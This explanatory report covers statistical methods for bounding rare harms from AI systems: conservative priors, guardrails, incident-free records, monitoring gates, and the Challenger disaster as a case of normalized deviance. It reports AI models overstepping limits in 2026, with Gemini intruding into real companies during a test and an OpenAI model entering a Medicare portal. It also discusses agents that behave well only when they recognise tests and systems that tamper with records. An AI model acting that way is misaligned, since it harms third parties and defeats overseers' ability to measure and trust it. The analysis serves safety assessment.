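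Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to beliefs about any number of ranges and to records with any number of failures. They ask how likely the software is to handle its next m demands correctly. The worst prior again puts each range's probability at a single point. They compare this prior with a uniform prior that gives the same probabilities to three ranges: below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The target is a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands correctly.

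| Failures so far | Total demands needed, uniform prior | Total demands needed, worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

The details that the uniform prior adds within each range therefore reduce the required testing by a factor of about five to ten. An assessor who used that prior only for convenience would have no evidence to justify this reduction.

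For some beliefs, one failure puts the target permanently out of reach. In this example, that happens if the middle range extends above about 1 in 4,600. The worst prior places all of the lowest range's probability at a failure rate of exactly zero, which the failure rules out. It places the middle range's probability at the upper end, so even an endless clean record afterwards can't show that the rate is lower. Salako and Muhammad reject the charge that this result is too conservative, arguing that the assessor never had evidence for the more favourable rates. Operators who want a budget to be recoverable after an incident therefore have to justify more detailed beliefs beforehand.

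### Using the most worrying plausible theory

The methods so far estimate a single harm rate. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead consider theories of how the world works, each of which gives a probability of harm for a given action in a given situation. A guardrail rejects the action if a cautious estimate of the probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

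Their simplest rule applies when observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution. It picks the theory with the highest value of

posterior probability of the theory × probability of harm according to the theory

With enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the probability under the chosen theory. This holds because the true theory eventually has a higher posterior probability than any other. If the rule still picks a different theory, that theory has a larger product of posterior probability and harm probability despite its smaller posterior, so it must give a higher probability of harm. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

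When observations depend on earlier ones, as they do when an agent's actions affect what it sees, the true theory may never become the most probable. But its posterior probability is unlikely to fall very far. One divided by that probability is a supermartingale, like the quantities behind the privacy filter of Whitehouse and colleagues and the e-process. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior probability. It follows that, at every step,

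true probability of harm ≤ largest product ÷ (δ × prior probability of the true theory)

This bound is often useless. If the true theory has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and δ is 1%, dividing by both multiplies the largest product by 100,000.

A tighter version uses only a set of plausible theories. It ranks all theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the total for itself and the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step. While it is in the set, the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

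These rules can also set a cap. Suppose the server operators initially consider three base harm rates equally likely: 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Each rate has a prior probability of one third, so with δ at 1%, α must be below 0.0033, and they use 0.003.

| Rule | Estimate after 10,000 clean decisions | Cap | Estimate after one harm | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 1 in 190,000 | 19 | 1 in 74,000 | 7.4 |
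| Largest product | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Set of plausible theories | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | none |

After a clean record, the worst rate has a posterior probability of about 1 in 42,000. One harm raises this to 0.45%, which is enough to bring the worst rate back into the set and stop the system. The simplest rule leaves the cap unchanged because the middle rate still has the largest product, so it would disappoint operators who want the budget to tighten after an incident.

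All of these results require the true theory to have a prior probability above zero.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a game with ten possible actions. Each action's average reward depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits, and the agent initially treated all 1,024 possible strings as equally likely. The game "exploded" and ended if a reward exceeded a threshold, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. They ran 10,000 games of at most 25 steps for each setting.

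The set-based guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little. It rejected few actions when α was close to 1, and the agent often died. Intermediate values performed about as well as averaging the probability of harm over all the theories. The largest-product guardrail was about as cautious as the set-based one with a low α, even though the data violated its assumption of independence.

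With 1,024 equally likely strings and δ at 5%, the theorem requires α to be below 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of this range. Larger values of α were less reliable than they appeared. The guardrail overestimated the probability of harm in most cases, but mainly for safer actions. It usually underestimated the probability for actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

The threshold applies to each action separately, so small risks add up across actions. When the threshold was 10%, even a guardrail that knew the true string allowed many deaths. If every action carried a 10% risk, 25 of them would cause an explosion 93% of the time. The experiment did not test what happens when every theory is wrong, because the true string was always among the candidates.

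### Later work on cautious oracles

Bengio and colleagues listed excessive caution as an open problem, because a simple theory that treats harmless actions as dangerous can remain plausible however much data arrives. They suggested that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops a related idea, in which an agent returns control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty suggests that further optimization is risky. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall against the best mentor shrinks towards zero over time, and that the agent, while optimizing, does not trigger any given simple event before a mentor has done so. The mentor has the same function as a base policy, and the guarantee depends on the mentor in the same way. The agent uses a universal prior that no computer can evaluate exactly, and the paper leaves computable approximations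 to future work.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends the caution to the wording of safety rules. It proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability that an output violates at least one plausible interpretation of a rule. This avoids relying on a single interpretation, but adding more can raise the estimate and never lower it. If ten interpretations each imply a 1% risk for separate reasons, the total is nearly 10%.

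In a third paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a neural network to estimate harm by approximating the Bayesian posterior, and using it as a guardrail. They worry that training might produce a predictor that systematically underestimates certain harms. They prove that the probability of this is at most the product of two quantities. The first is the largest share of such predictors at any level of training error, before training has favoured any of them. The second is the factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both quantities are small but do not measure them.

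Their argument requires that developers never reward or select a predictor for the consequences of using it. Developers may include deployment outcomes in the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations. An adaptive budget could easily break this condition. For example, if operators tried several harm predictors and kept the one that had allowed the most useful work without an incident, they would be selecting for predictors that permit large budgets.

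The theorem covers dangerous patterns that require many coordinated errors, but not mistakes caused by too little data, which are the main concern when a harm has never occurred.

### If every hypothesis is wrong

Beta updating and the conservative methods above assume that every decision carries the same independent risk. Real failures often cluster, for instance when a software update introduces a fault that affects thousands of decisions. A run without failures is then weaker evidence than its length suggests, because its decisions largely repeat the same test. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) include doubt about independence in the calculation. The assessor states how confident they are in independence, and the method finds the worst case over the possible dependence as well. This can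 raise the worst-case estimate, since Salako and Muhammad report from later work of this kind that small departures from independence can have a significant effect.

The theory-based guardrail faces a broader version of the objection, because nobody can list every way the world might work. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to it in KL divergence. Those theories can still be badly wrong about rare harms. Suppose the true rate is 1 in a million and a theory puts it at 1 in a billion. This error lowers the theory's expected log-likelihood by only about 0.000006 nats per decision. If its predictions of routine events beat those of a rival with the correct harm rate by more than this, the posterior will favor it, and the guardrail will use a rate a thousand times too low.

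The records may also be wrong. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare a theory of when harm occurs with a theory of when someone records it. The two theories make identical predictions while the recording works, so data from that period cannot separate them. If the recording fails, the data will fit the theory about records better. Their best answer is to keep both theories in the plausible set and treat tampering with the records as a harm, so that the system avoids even the first instance of tampering.

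A more modest reply is to show when the prior fits the data poorly. Zhao, Robu and colleagues replace the single prior with a set of beta-like priors, specified by ranges for the expected rate and the weight of the prior. If the observed frequency falls outside the expected range, the range of estimates can widen. Suppose the server operators expect a rate between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000, and give this belief the weight of 1,000 to 100,000 decisions. After 10,000 decisions without harm, the highest estimate is 1 in 110,000, which permits a cap of 11. If one of the 10,000 had caused harm, the highest estimate would be 1 in 11,000, and the range of estimates would be about nine times as wide. The operators would lose nearly all of their budget and also learn that their expectations were probably wrong. This warning works only after a harm, because a clean record is also consistent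 with a belief that is too optimistic.

### If operators choose the prior to get the budget they want

Using the formula for the beta mean, operators can get a cap of c after n clean decisions by setting the prior parameter a to tolerance × n ÷ c. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a cap of 100 after 10,000 clean decisions gives a = 0.0001 × 10,000 ÷ 100 = 0.01, the most optimistic prior in the first table.

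Using the data to choose the prior makes the problem worse, because a clean record always fits best under whichever prior puts the most probability on harm rates near zero. The probability of 10,000 clean decisions in a row is about 91% under Beta(0.01, 1) and about 1 in 10,000 under Beta(1, 1), so a comparison based on fit would favour Beta(0.01, 1), the more optimistic prior, by about 9,000 to 1.

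Conservative inference leaves less room for manipulation because it requires only a few numbers, and outsiders can examine each of them. But the result still depends heavily on those numbers. In the server example, raising the prior confidence from 90% to 95% removes the need for any clean decisions. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on the fraction of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that turned out to be free of dangerous faults. An insurer or regulator could check such a figure, though a new type of AI system may have few predecessors similar enough to count.

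The 2026 predictor paper acknowledges that someone could engineer the prior or the data collection so that even a calculation done honestly leads to a harmful result. Its guarantee assumes that nobody has done so.

Operators can reduce the temptation by fixing the prior before deployment and giving reasons for it. They can also calculate the budget under several defensible priors and use the smallest. If the server operators consider all three priors in the first table defensible, 10,000 clean decisions give them a budget of 0 bits.

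## How much does an incident-free period show?

When operators observe no harm of the relevant kind over a run of decisions, a Bayesian estimate of the harm rate depends mostly on the prior. They can instead set the prior aside and ask which harm rates would have made this clean record unlikely. This gives an upper limit on the harm rate that is easy to calculate but weak for rare harms. The limit also assumes that the operators noticed every harm and that the system will keep behaving as it did during the record.

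### The rule of three

If each decision independently causes harm with probability p, the probability of n clean decisions in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To exclude a rate with 95% confidence, operators need a record so long that a system with that rate would produce it at most 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pn) to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3, so

highest rate not excluded ≈ 3 ÷ n

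This is the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The table applies the rule to incident-free records of the base policy in the server example, where the tolerance is 1 in 10,000.

| Clean decisions | Excludes harm rates above | Cap this supports |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | none |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 (imitation only) |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
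| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |

To conclude after an incident-free year that the harm rate is 1 in 10 million, and to raise the cap to 1,000, operators need 30 million decisions without an incident.

A short incident-free record is strong evidence against a high harm rate, but it hardly separates two low ones. After 10,000 decisions without harm, the evidence favours a harm rate of 1 in a million over a rate of 1 in 1,000 by about 22,000 to 1. But a system with a rate of 1 in a million gets through 10,000 decisions without harm 99% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 100 million does so 99.99% of the time. The record therefore favours the safer system by a factor of only 1.01. If the two rates were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the lower one rises from 50% to just 50.2%.

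A clean record is also a poor guide to how long a system will keep running without harm. Under a uniform prior, the chance that a system with n clean decisions completes another m without harm is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). When m equals n, that is about one half, so a system that has run for a year without harm has roughly even odds of completing a second year with the same number of decisions.

### Targets that testing can't reach

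A common requirement for flight-critical aircraft systems is a catastrophic failure rate below 1 in a billion per hour. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 copies running day and night. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues recount, some systems have to be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free testing could give enough confidence in them. Such targets are called ultra-high reliability. The classic statements of this problem for software are two papers from 1993, one by Littlewood and Strigini and the other by Butler and Finelli.

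Self-driving cars face a milder version of this problem. A widely cited study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that they would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. This figure comes from the rule of three, with 3 divided by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. For a fleet 20% safer than human drivers, the RAND method requires about 5 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 225 years. The fleet would cause about 43 deaths over those miles.

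By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. The company announced in July 2025 that its cars had covered 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel, more than a third of the distance in the first RAND figure. But the calculation assumes that the vehicle and conditions stay the same, and developers update their cars constantly. Waymo had also simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, but those miles are evidence about real deaths only to the extent that the simulator reproduces what causes them.

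Less demanding targets are easier to demonstrate. For a farm vehicle on closed land, one failure per 1,000 miles might be acceptable, and about 3,000 miles without a failure would be enough to show that the vehicle meets that target.

### Harms that nobody noticed

The rule of three counts decisions without harm, while operators have only decisions without *recorded* harm. If they detect each harm with probability d, a decision adds a harm to the record with probability dp, and the limit becomes

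highest rate not excluded ≈ 3 ÷ (d × n)

If monitoring detects 10% of incidents, 10,000 decisions with no recorded incident provide as much evidence as 1,000 fully observed ones. They rule out only incident rates above 3 in 1,000. A cap of 100, which requires 3 million incident-free decisions under full detection, would require 30 million with no recorded incident.

Operators rarely know the detection rate d. They could estimate it by planting harmful actions in the logs and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 5 of 50, the best estimate is 10%, but the 95% lower confidence bound is about 4%, which raises the requirement to 75 million decisions. Even that figure assumes real harms are as easy to spot as planted ones. If operators keep adjusting a system until incidents stop appearing, they may be selecting for harms their reviewers miss.

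Detection can also get worse as a system improves. Companies testing self-driving cars count disengagements, the occasions when control passes to the human safety driver. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn against treating a falling count as evidence of safety. Better driving software probably leads safety drivers to trust the car more and watch the road less, which makes them less able to take over when they should.

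### Harms that take months to surface

Some harms are recorded, but only long after the decision that caused them. Several incidents in 2026 took months to be recorded, although AI companies were testing or training the systems at the time.

In May, Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The exercise was meant to involve a fictional company, but a real one had the same name, and the model had internet access by mistake. Irregular says it notified the AI labs in late July, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), and Google publicly confirmed the intrusions on 18 September.

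On 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified the responsible agency 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that the company discovered the access in August and sent its warning to a general email address. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and said the access occurred during internal training and evaluation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Anyone who reviewed the public record in July or August would have concluded that no AI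 agent had ever done so.

Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI published six more incidents on 16 September and was introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally. By mid-October it had published 19, most of them from May or June, according to *Fortune*. A better reporting process makes earlier and later periods hard to compare, because the number of recorded incidents can rise even when the system is no more dangerous than before.

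To allow for delay, operators can count only decisions old enough for any harm to have surfaced. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a day and has run for 90 days without a recorded harm. If any harm would already have been recorded, the 9 million decisions rule out harm rates above 1 in 3 million and support a cap of 300. If harms take 84 days to surface, only the first six days count, and those 600,000 decisions support a cap of 20. If operators also detect only 10% of harms, the cap falls to 2.

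Before the period begins, operators also have to decide what counts as a harm. Google said that the May intrusions had caused no damage and that it did not consider them misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). By that account, the three intrusions would appear in a log of unauthorized access but not in a log of damage.

### Does a record under one cap support another?

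A low harm rate under the optimized policy doesn't limit the base policy's rate, because the quantilizer bound works in only one direction. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% of base actions never takes the lower-scoring 90%. It could run for years without harm even if the base policy caused harm once in 100 decisions, provided that all the harm came from those lower-scoring actions. Its clean record therefore doesn't show that imitation is a safe fallback, because a system that reverts to imitation starts taking those actions again.

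Operators can keep learning about the base policy by having the system imitate it on a random share of decisions. If that share is 10%, an incident-free record of 10,000 decisions includes about 1,000 from the base policy, enough to rule out base harm rates above 3 in 1,000.

An incident-free record can support a looser cap without any estimate of the base harm rate. Suppose a quantilizer moves from the top 10% of actions to the top 1%, with the same base distribution and scores. Every action in the top 1% is also in the top 10%, and the new policy takes it ten times as often, so the harm rate in any given situation can rise at most tenfold. The table shows how long an incident-free record operators need to be 95% confident that a cap of 100 will keep the harm rate at or below 1 in 10,000.

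| Cap during the record | Clean decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 3 million |
| 10 | 300,000 |
| 50 | 60,000 |
| 100 | 30,000 |

In general, operators have to multiply the required length of the record by the largest factor by which the new policy raises the probability of any action. If the new policy takes an action that the old one never took, the factor is infinite and the record gives no guarantee. Retraining can easily cause this, since a policy trained for a cap of 100 may favour actions that a policy trained for a cap of 10 had abandoned, even though both respect their caps. The factor covers only one decision, so if stronger selection leads the system into new situations, or if harm takes several decisions, the factors multiply as they do in the trajectory bound.

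A clean record under a loose cap may not show that a tighter cap is safe. When a quantilizer goes back from the top 1% of actions to the top 10%, nine in ten of its actions come from a group it has not been using, so the record contains no evidence about them. Operators who tighten the cap after an alarm therefore still depend on their estimate of the base harm rate.

### Evidence from a stricter or looser gate

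For a gate that blocks actions, evidence transfers the other way, from loose to strict. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how much an organization can learn from existing logs before it changes a deployed agent. In its setting, a monitor scores the risk of each step the agent proposes, and a gate uses the score to allow the step, refuse it and let the agent try again, or end the episode.

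If a system allowed every step, the organization can replay its log under a stricter gate. Episodes that the stricter gate would not have interrupted keep their recorded outcomes. The others stop at the first step above the threshold, and the organization decides in advance how to value a stopped episode. Replaying a strict gate's log under a looser gate does not work, because the log does not record what the agent would have done after a blocked step. *AGENT-RISK* therefore advises logging under the most permissive gate that is safe.

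The log also has to record when each harm occurred. A gate that would have ended an episode at step 2 would have prevented a harm at step 3 but not one at step 1, and a log that records only that the episode caused harm doesn't show which occurred. In a test with 300 episodes, the upper limit on the harm rate under a stopping gate was 6.4% with the timing of each harm and 15.9% without it. More episodes logged without timing would not have resolved the ambiguity.

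Gates that let the agent try again are harder to assess because no log shows how the agent reacts to a refusal. The researchers recorded 7,200 episodes of an agent in a test environment and evaluated two such gates against a rule that allowed harm in at most 25% of episodes and required success in at least 37%.

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
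| With blocked episodes rerun from saved states | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| In live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The log alone was not enough to accept or reject either gate. Rerunning only the blocked episodes led to the same decisions as the live runs, which were to reject gate 1 and approve gate 2. The reruns used about half as much agent activity as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably. But these harms were common. Ruling out a harm rate as low as 1 in a million among blocked episodes would require rerunning millions of them.

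### Failures that appear only later

Some failures have little or no chance of appearing in a record made under weak selection. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law tend to appear one after another as optimization gets stronger, so success against the early ones is no reason to think the later ones are under control. The last to appear is adversarial Goodhart, in which an intelligent agent manipulates the score. A large enough search space is bound to include strategies for doing this. An agent following one has a reason to behave well until testing ends, and the system's own search finds such strategies only once it is powerful enough.

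A likelihood-ratio cap limits how suddenly such failures can appear, because the highest possible rate of a manipulative strategy rises only in proportion to the cap. A KL limit doesn't provide this protection. The cap also doesn't help if a later update to the base distribution adds a strategy that was missing from it during the incident-free period.

Behaviour can also depend on whether the system appears to be under test. In *AGENT-RISK*, test results carry over to deployment only for cues that also occurred during testing, such as signs of an evaluation or a notice that a gate is active. The researchers checked this by telling the agent about the gate. It then abandoned 181 of 400 episodes, more than they had predicted from logs without the notice. This agent was not trying to evade oversight, but an agent that was trying could behave well whenever it recognized a test. No number of recognizable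 tests would then give evidence about the rest of its behaviour.

### New versions and new environments

AI developers replace their models often, and after each replacement it is unclear how much of the old record still counts. A new model may not reproduce any of the old model's logged episodes, even when given the same inputs and random seeds. In *AGENT-RISK*'s test of 99 episodes, the original model reproduced all of them and a new model reproduced none. Zhao, Robu and colleagues note that a fatal failure usually forces a redesign, which may also make the earlier data obsolete.

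Test results also depend on the environment in which the agent starts. In another *AGENT-RISK* experiment, a second agent took over a workspace that a first agent had already altered. The second agent's harm rate was 17.8% in tests that started from a clean workspace, but 11.5% in live runs. The clean tests overestimated harm here, but they could underestimate it elsewhere. Tests that started from a copy of the workspace saved at the handover came within half a percentage point of the live rate.

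Zhao, Salako and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to two unknown harm rates, one for the old version and one for the new. In addition to their beliefs about the old version, the assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse. The same mathematics applies to a car that moves to a new city.

In the paper's example, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needed 69 million fatality-free miles to show that the old version was as safe as human drivers. The middle column below gives the further fatality-free miles the new version needs to support the same claim. The last column applies the paper's theorem to the server example, where the old version has 830,000 clean decisions and the claim is a harm rate below 1 in a million.

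| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles | Further decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 240,000 |
| 80% | 170 million | 2.2 million |

If an assessor is 80% confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the new version still needs more testing than the old one did, despite the old one's clean record. In the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs, there is a 20% chance that the old version was almost perfect and the new one just misses the required rate. The old version's clean record can't count against that possibility, so all the evidence against it has to come from the new version. Past a certain point, more incident-free miles in the old version even increase the testing required, because they make it more plausible that the old version was exceptionally good and the new one is worse.

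An assessor would be justified in discarding the old record and starting again with 69 million miles only if they had independent grounds for 90% confidence that the new version meets the engineering goal. Believing that the new version is probably no worse than its predecessor is weaker than having that confidence.

Raising a cap also changes the version, but in this case operators have little reason to be confident that the new version is no worse. The factor between the two caps is the better guide, as long as the base distribution and the scores stay the same.

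### What a system can learn before it commits

When a record is too short, waiting longer for evidence sometimes doesn't help. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) proves that this happens when the only informative actions are the ones that safety restricts.

One example is a controller running a device that may be healthy or worn. Stronger commands earn more reward, but in a worn device each command u uses up θu² of a fixed heat allowance d₀, where θ measures the wear. After each command, the controller gets a noisy reading of θu, with noise variance σ². A healthy device never heats up, so if the device were known to be healthy, the controller would use full power throughout. But the controller has to stay safe in both cases, so until it has evidence that the device is healthy, the squares of its commands can't add up to more than d₀/θ.

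Those squares also determine how much it learns. The evidence separating the two cases, measured as a KL divergence, is at most

θ × d₀ ÷ (2σ²)

The total evidence the controller can gather has a ceiling that doesn't depend on how long the device runs. The ceiling is the same whether the controller spreads small commands over a million rounds or uses a few large ones. But the evidence it needs grows with the length of the run. If the permitted probability of a safety violation over T rounds is 1/T², the controller needs about 2 ln T nats of evidence before it can reliably treat the device as healthy.

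With θ = 1, d₀ = 4, σ = 1 and a maximum command of 1, at most 2 nats are available, but a run of 1,000 rounds requires about 13.8. A controller built for a device known to be healthy would earn 1,000, while one that always stays within the worn device's allowance would earn about 63. Saligrama's bound implies that any controller that is safe in both cases must lose at least about 7% of that gap on average when the device is healthy, and this share doesn't shrink in longer runs.

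The proof depends on the order of events. Saligrama uses "commitment" for the first action that would leave no safe way to continue if the device were worn. The reading that follows this action would be informative, but it comes too late to justify the action. Similarly, operators can't justify loosening a budget with outcomes they would see only after loosening it.

Adaptation does work when the system has a safe experiment that it can repeat, that keeps producing information, and that returns it to a state from which it can continue safely. In Saligrama's example, a vehicle must learn about its own brakes. Braking as hard as possible is the safest action and also an informative one, so a controller can learn while it operates. Its average shortfall per round, compared with a controller that knew the brakes from the start, shrinks towards zero.

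A constant cap on each decision can meet these conditions. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% takes an action from the top 1% about once in ten decisions, so evidence about a cap of 100 keeps accumulating for as long as operators accept the risk. A fixed total of bits for the whole deployment is more like the allowance for heat. With 67 bits, a system can draw from the top 1% ten times before it has to revert to imitation. If none of those ten draws causes harm, they exclude only harm rates above 26%, however long the system then imitates without an incident.

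## Why do organizations relax limits after quiet periods?

Organizations often loosen their limits after a short period without harm, even though such a short record can't show that a rare harm has become rarer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named one form of this the normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to accept departures from its own standards because nothing bad has followed. Her main case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Investigators collected enough documents about the part that failed to trace how a single safety limit changed over nine years.

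### How the O-ring limit moved

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, the second a backup for the first, sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. According to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, neither NASA nor the contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the original limit on damage was effectively zero.

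In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened slightly when it should have closed, which could leave the backup ring with nothing to press against. In December 1982 NASA formally accepted that the joint had no dependable backup. Its rules required such systems to survive a single failure, so it approved a documented waiver of that rule the following March, about a week before the next flight.

By then the rings had already suffered damage in flight.

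| Date | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas erodes 0.053 inches of a primary ring | The next flight's review does not mention it |
| February 1984 | Primary rings erode in two joints | NASA accepts some erosion, with a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, heat reaches a backup ring for the first time | NASA calls the risk acceptable |
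| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never seals and loses 0.171 inches; the backup loses 0.032 | NASA imposes a "launch constraint", then waives it for six flights in a row |

The 1984 limit came from a calculation and a laboratory test. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion had held pressure in the test. That left a margin of about 5%. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, later cited a test in which a ring sealed with 0.125 inches missing. He compared this with the worst erosion found in the joints between segments, 0.053 inches, and described the margin as more than a factor of two.

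The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, rejected this kind of reasoning in an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He argued that if a crack runs a third of the way through a bridge beam, the bridge has no safety factor, rather than a safety factor of three, because the beam was never supposed to crack. The erosion model was also a curve fitted to scattered data, with some points at twice the predicted value.

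The ring that failed in April 1985 lost more than twice the latest model's maximum of 0.070 inches. Mulloy concluded that this ring had never been able to seal and that a low-pressure leak test had missed the fault, so NASA raised the test pressure. But the test blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas, so raising the pressure made the warning sign, O-ring damage, more common. Nozzle O-rings had damage or other anomalies on 12% of flights after tests at 50 pounds per square inch, 56% after tests at 100 pounds, and 88% after tests at 200 pounds.

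In December 1985 Thiokol asked for the problem to be closed in NASA's tracking system, although engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Presidential Commission asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request, why he had done so, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, an entry in NASA's records marked the problem closed. Mulloy testified that the entry was a clerical error, but because of it the constraint did not come up in Challenger's readiness review.

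### What people knew on the eve of the launch

The forecast for the launch was about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers had tested how well a squeezed O-ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. The ring stayed in contact at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had not regained contact after ten minutes at 50°F. In flight, a backup ring that had not sealed within a third of a second of ignition had only a slight chance of sealing later.

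On a conference call that evening, the engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the coldest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, a NASA manager said he was appalled by the recommendation, and someone pointed out that gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest for a delay, could not quantify his concern. Thiokol's managers left the call for half an hour. During that break, one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When they returned, they recommended launching.

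Lund testified that in every earlier review Thiokol had needed to prove that the motor was ready. That night he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that it would fail, and they couldn't. The senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the engineers' objections or the six waivers.

NASA and Thiokol missed evidence in the flight history because they looked only at flights with damaged rings, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. The Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of 20 at 66°F or above. The boosters from one of the warmer flights had sunk, so its rings couldn't be inspected, which leaves three of 19. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250.

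That comparison counts only the joints between segments. The commission's table also lists heat damage in the nozzle joints, and if we include it, ten of the 19 warm flights had damage. The same pattern would then arise by chance about 11% of the time. So the record supported the engineers, but less decisively than the commission's graphs suggest, and how strongly it supported them depended on knowing which joints to compare. Nobody could use the record to show that a launch was safe, because Challenger's joints were at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than any in it.

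### Vaughan's explanation

Actions that looked like violations after the accident had often followed NASA's procedures, and the engineers who opposed the final launch had themselves signed off on earlier flights with eroded O-rings. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes how she changed her mind after finding this in NASA's records. She had gone looking for misconduct, assuming, as most people did from the commission's findings, that managers under pressure had knowingly gambled.

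She found the same sequence of decisions repeated from flight to flight. Engineers treated new damage as a possible sign of danger, analysed it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle then flew safely, and both the analysis and the flight became precedents for the next decision. Each new limit looked only slightly looser than the last, and nobody compared it with the original limit of zero.

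Vaughan attributes this to three conditions acting together. The sequence itself built a shared belief that the joint was safe. Budget cuts and a crowded schedule led both engineers and managers to see compromises between cost and safety as ordinary engineering. Information was also lost as it moved up the organization, so that thick packages of analysis and day-long arguments were reduced to two pages and ten minutes at the top review. After the cold flight of January 1985, for example, an 18-page briefing was cut to a single chart, which left out the discussion of temperature.

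The pattern of warnings made them easy to discount. Several clean flights often followed a damaged one, so the latest fix seemed to have worked. Some damage seemed to have a cause unlikely to recur, such as a record cold spell. As damage became frequent, people came to treat it as routine.

Feynman found that standards had slipped for the turbine blades of the shuttle's main engines, as they had for the joint. NASA seems to have started from a civil aviation rule that certifies an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines each run twice that long without failure, with any cracked blade counting as a failure. Engineers then found cracks after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, which removed the factor of two. It also argued that a crack was only a maintenance matter as long as no blade had broken.

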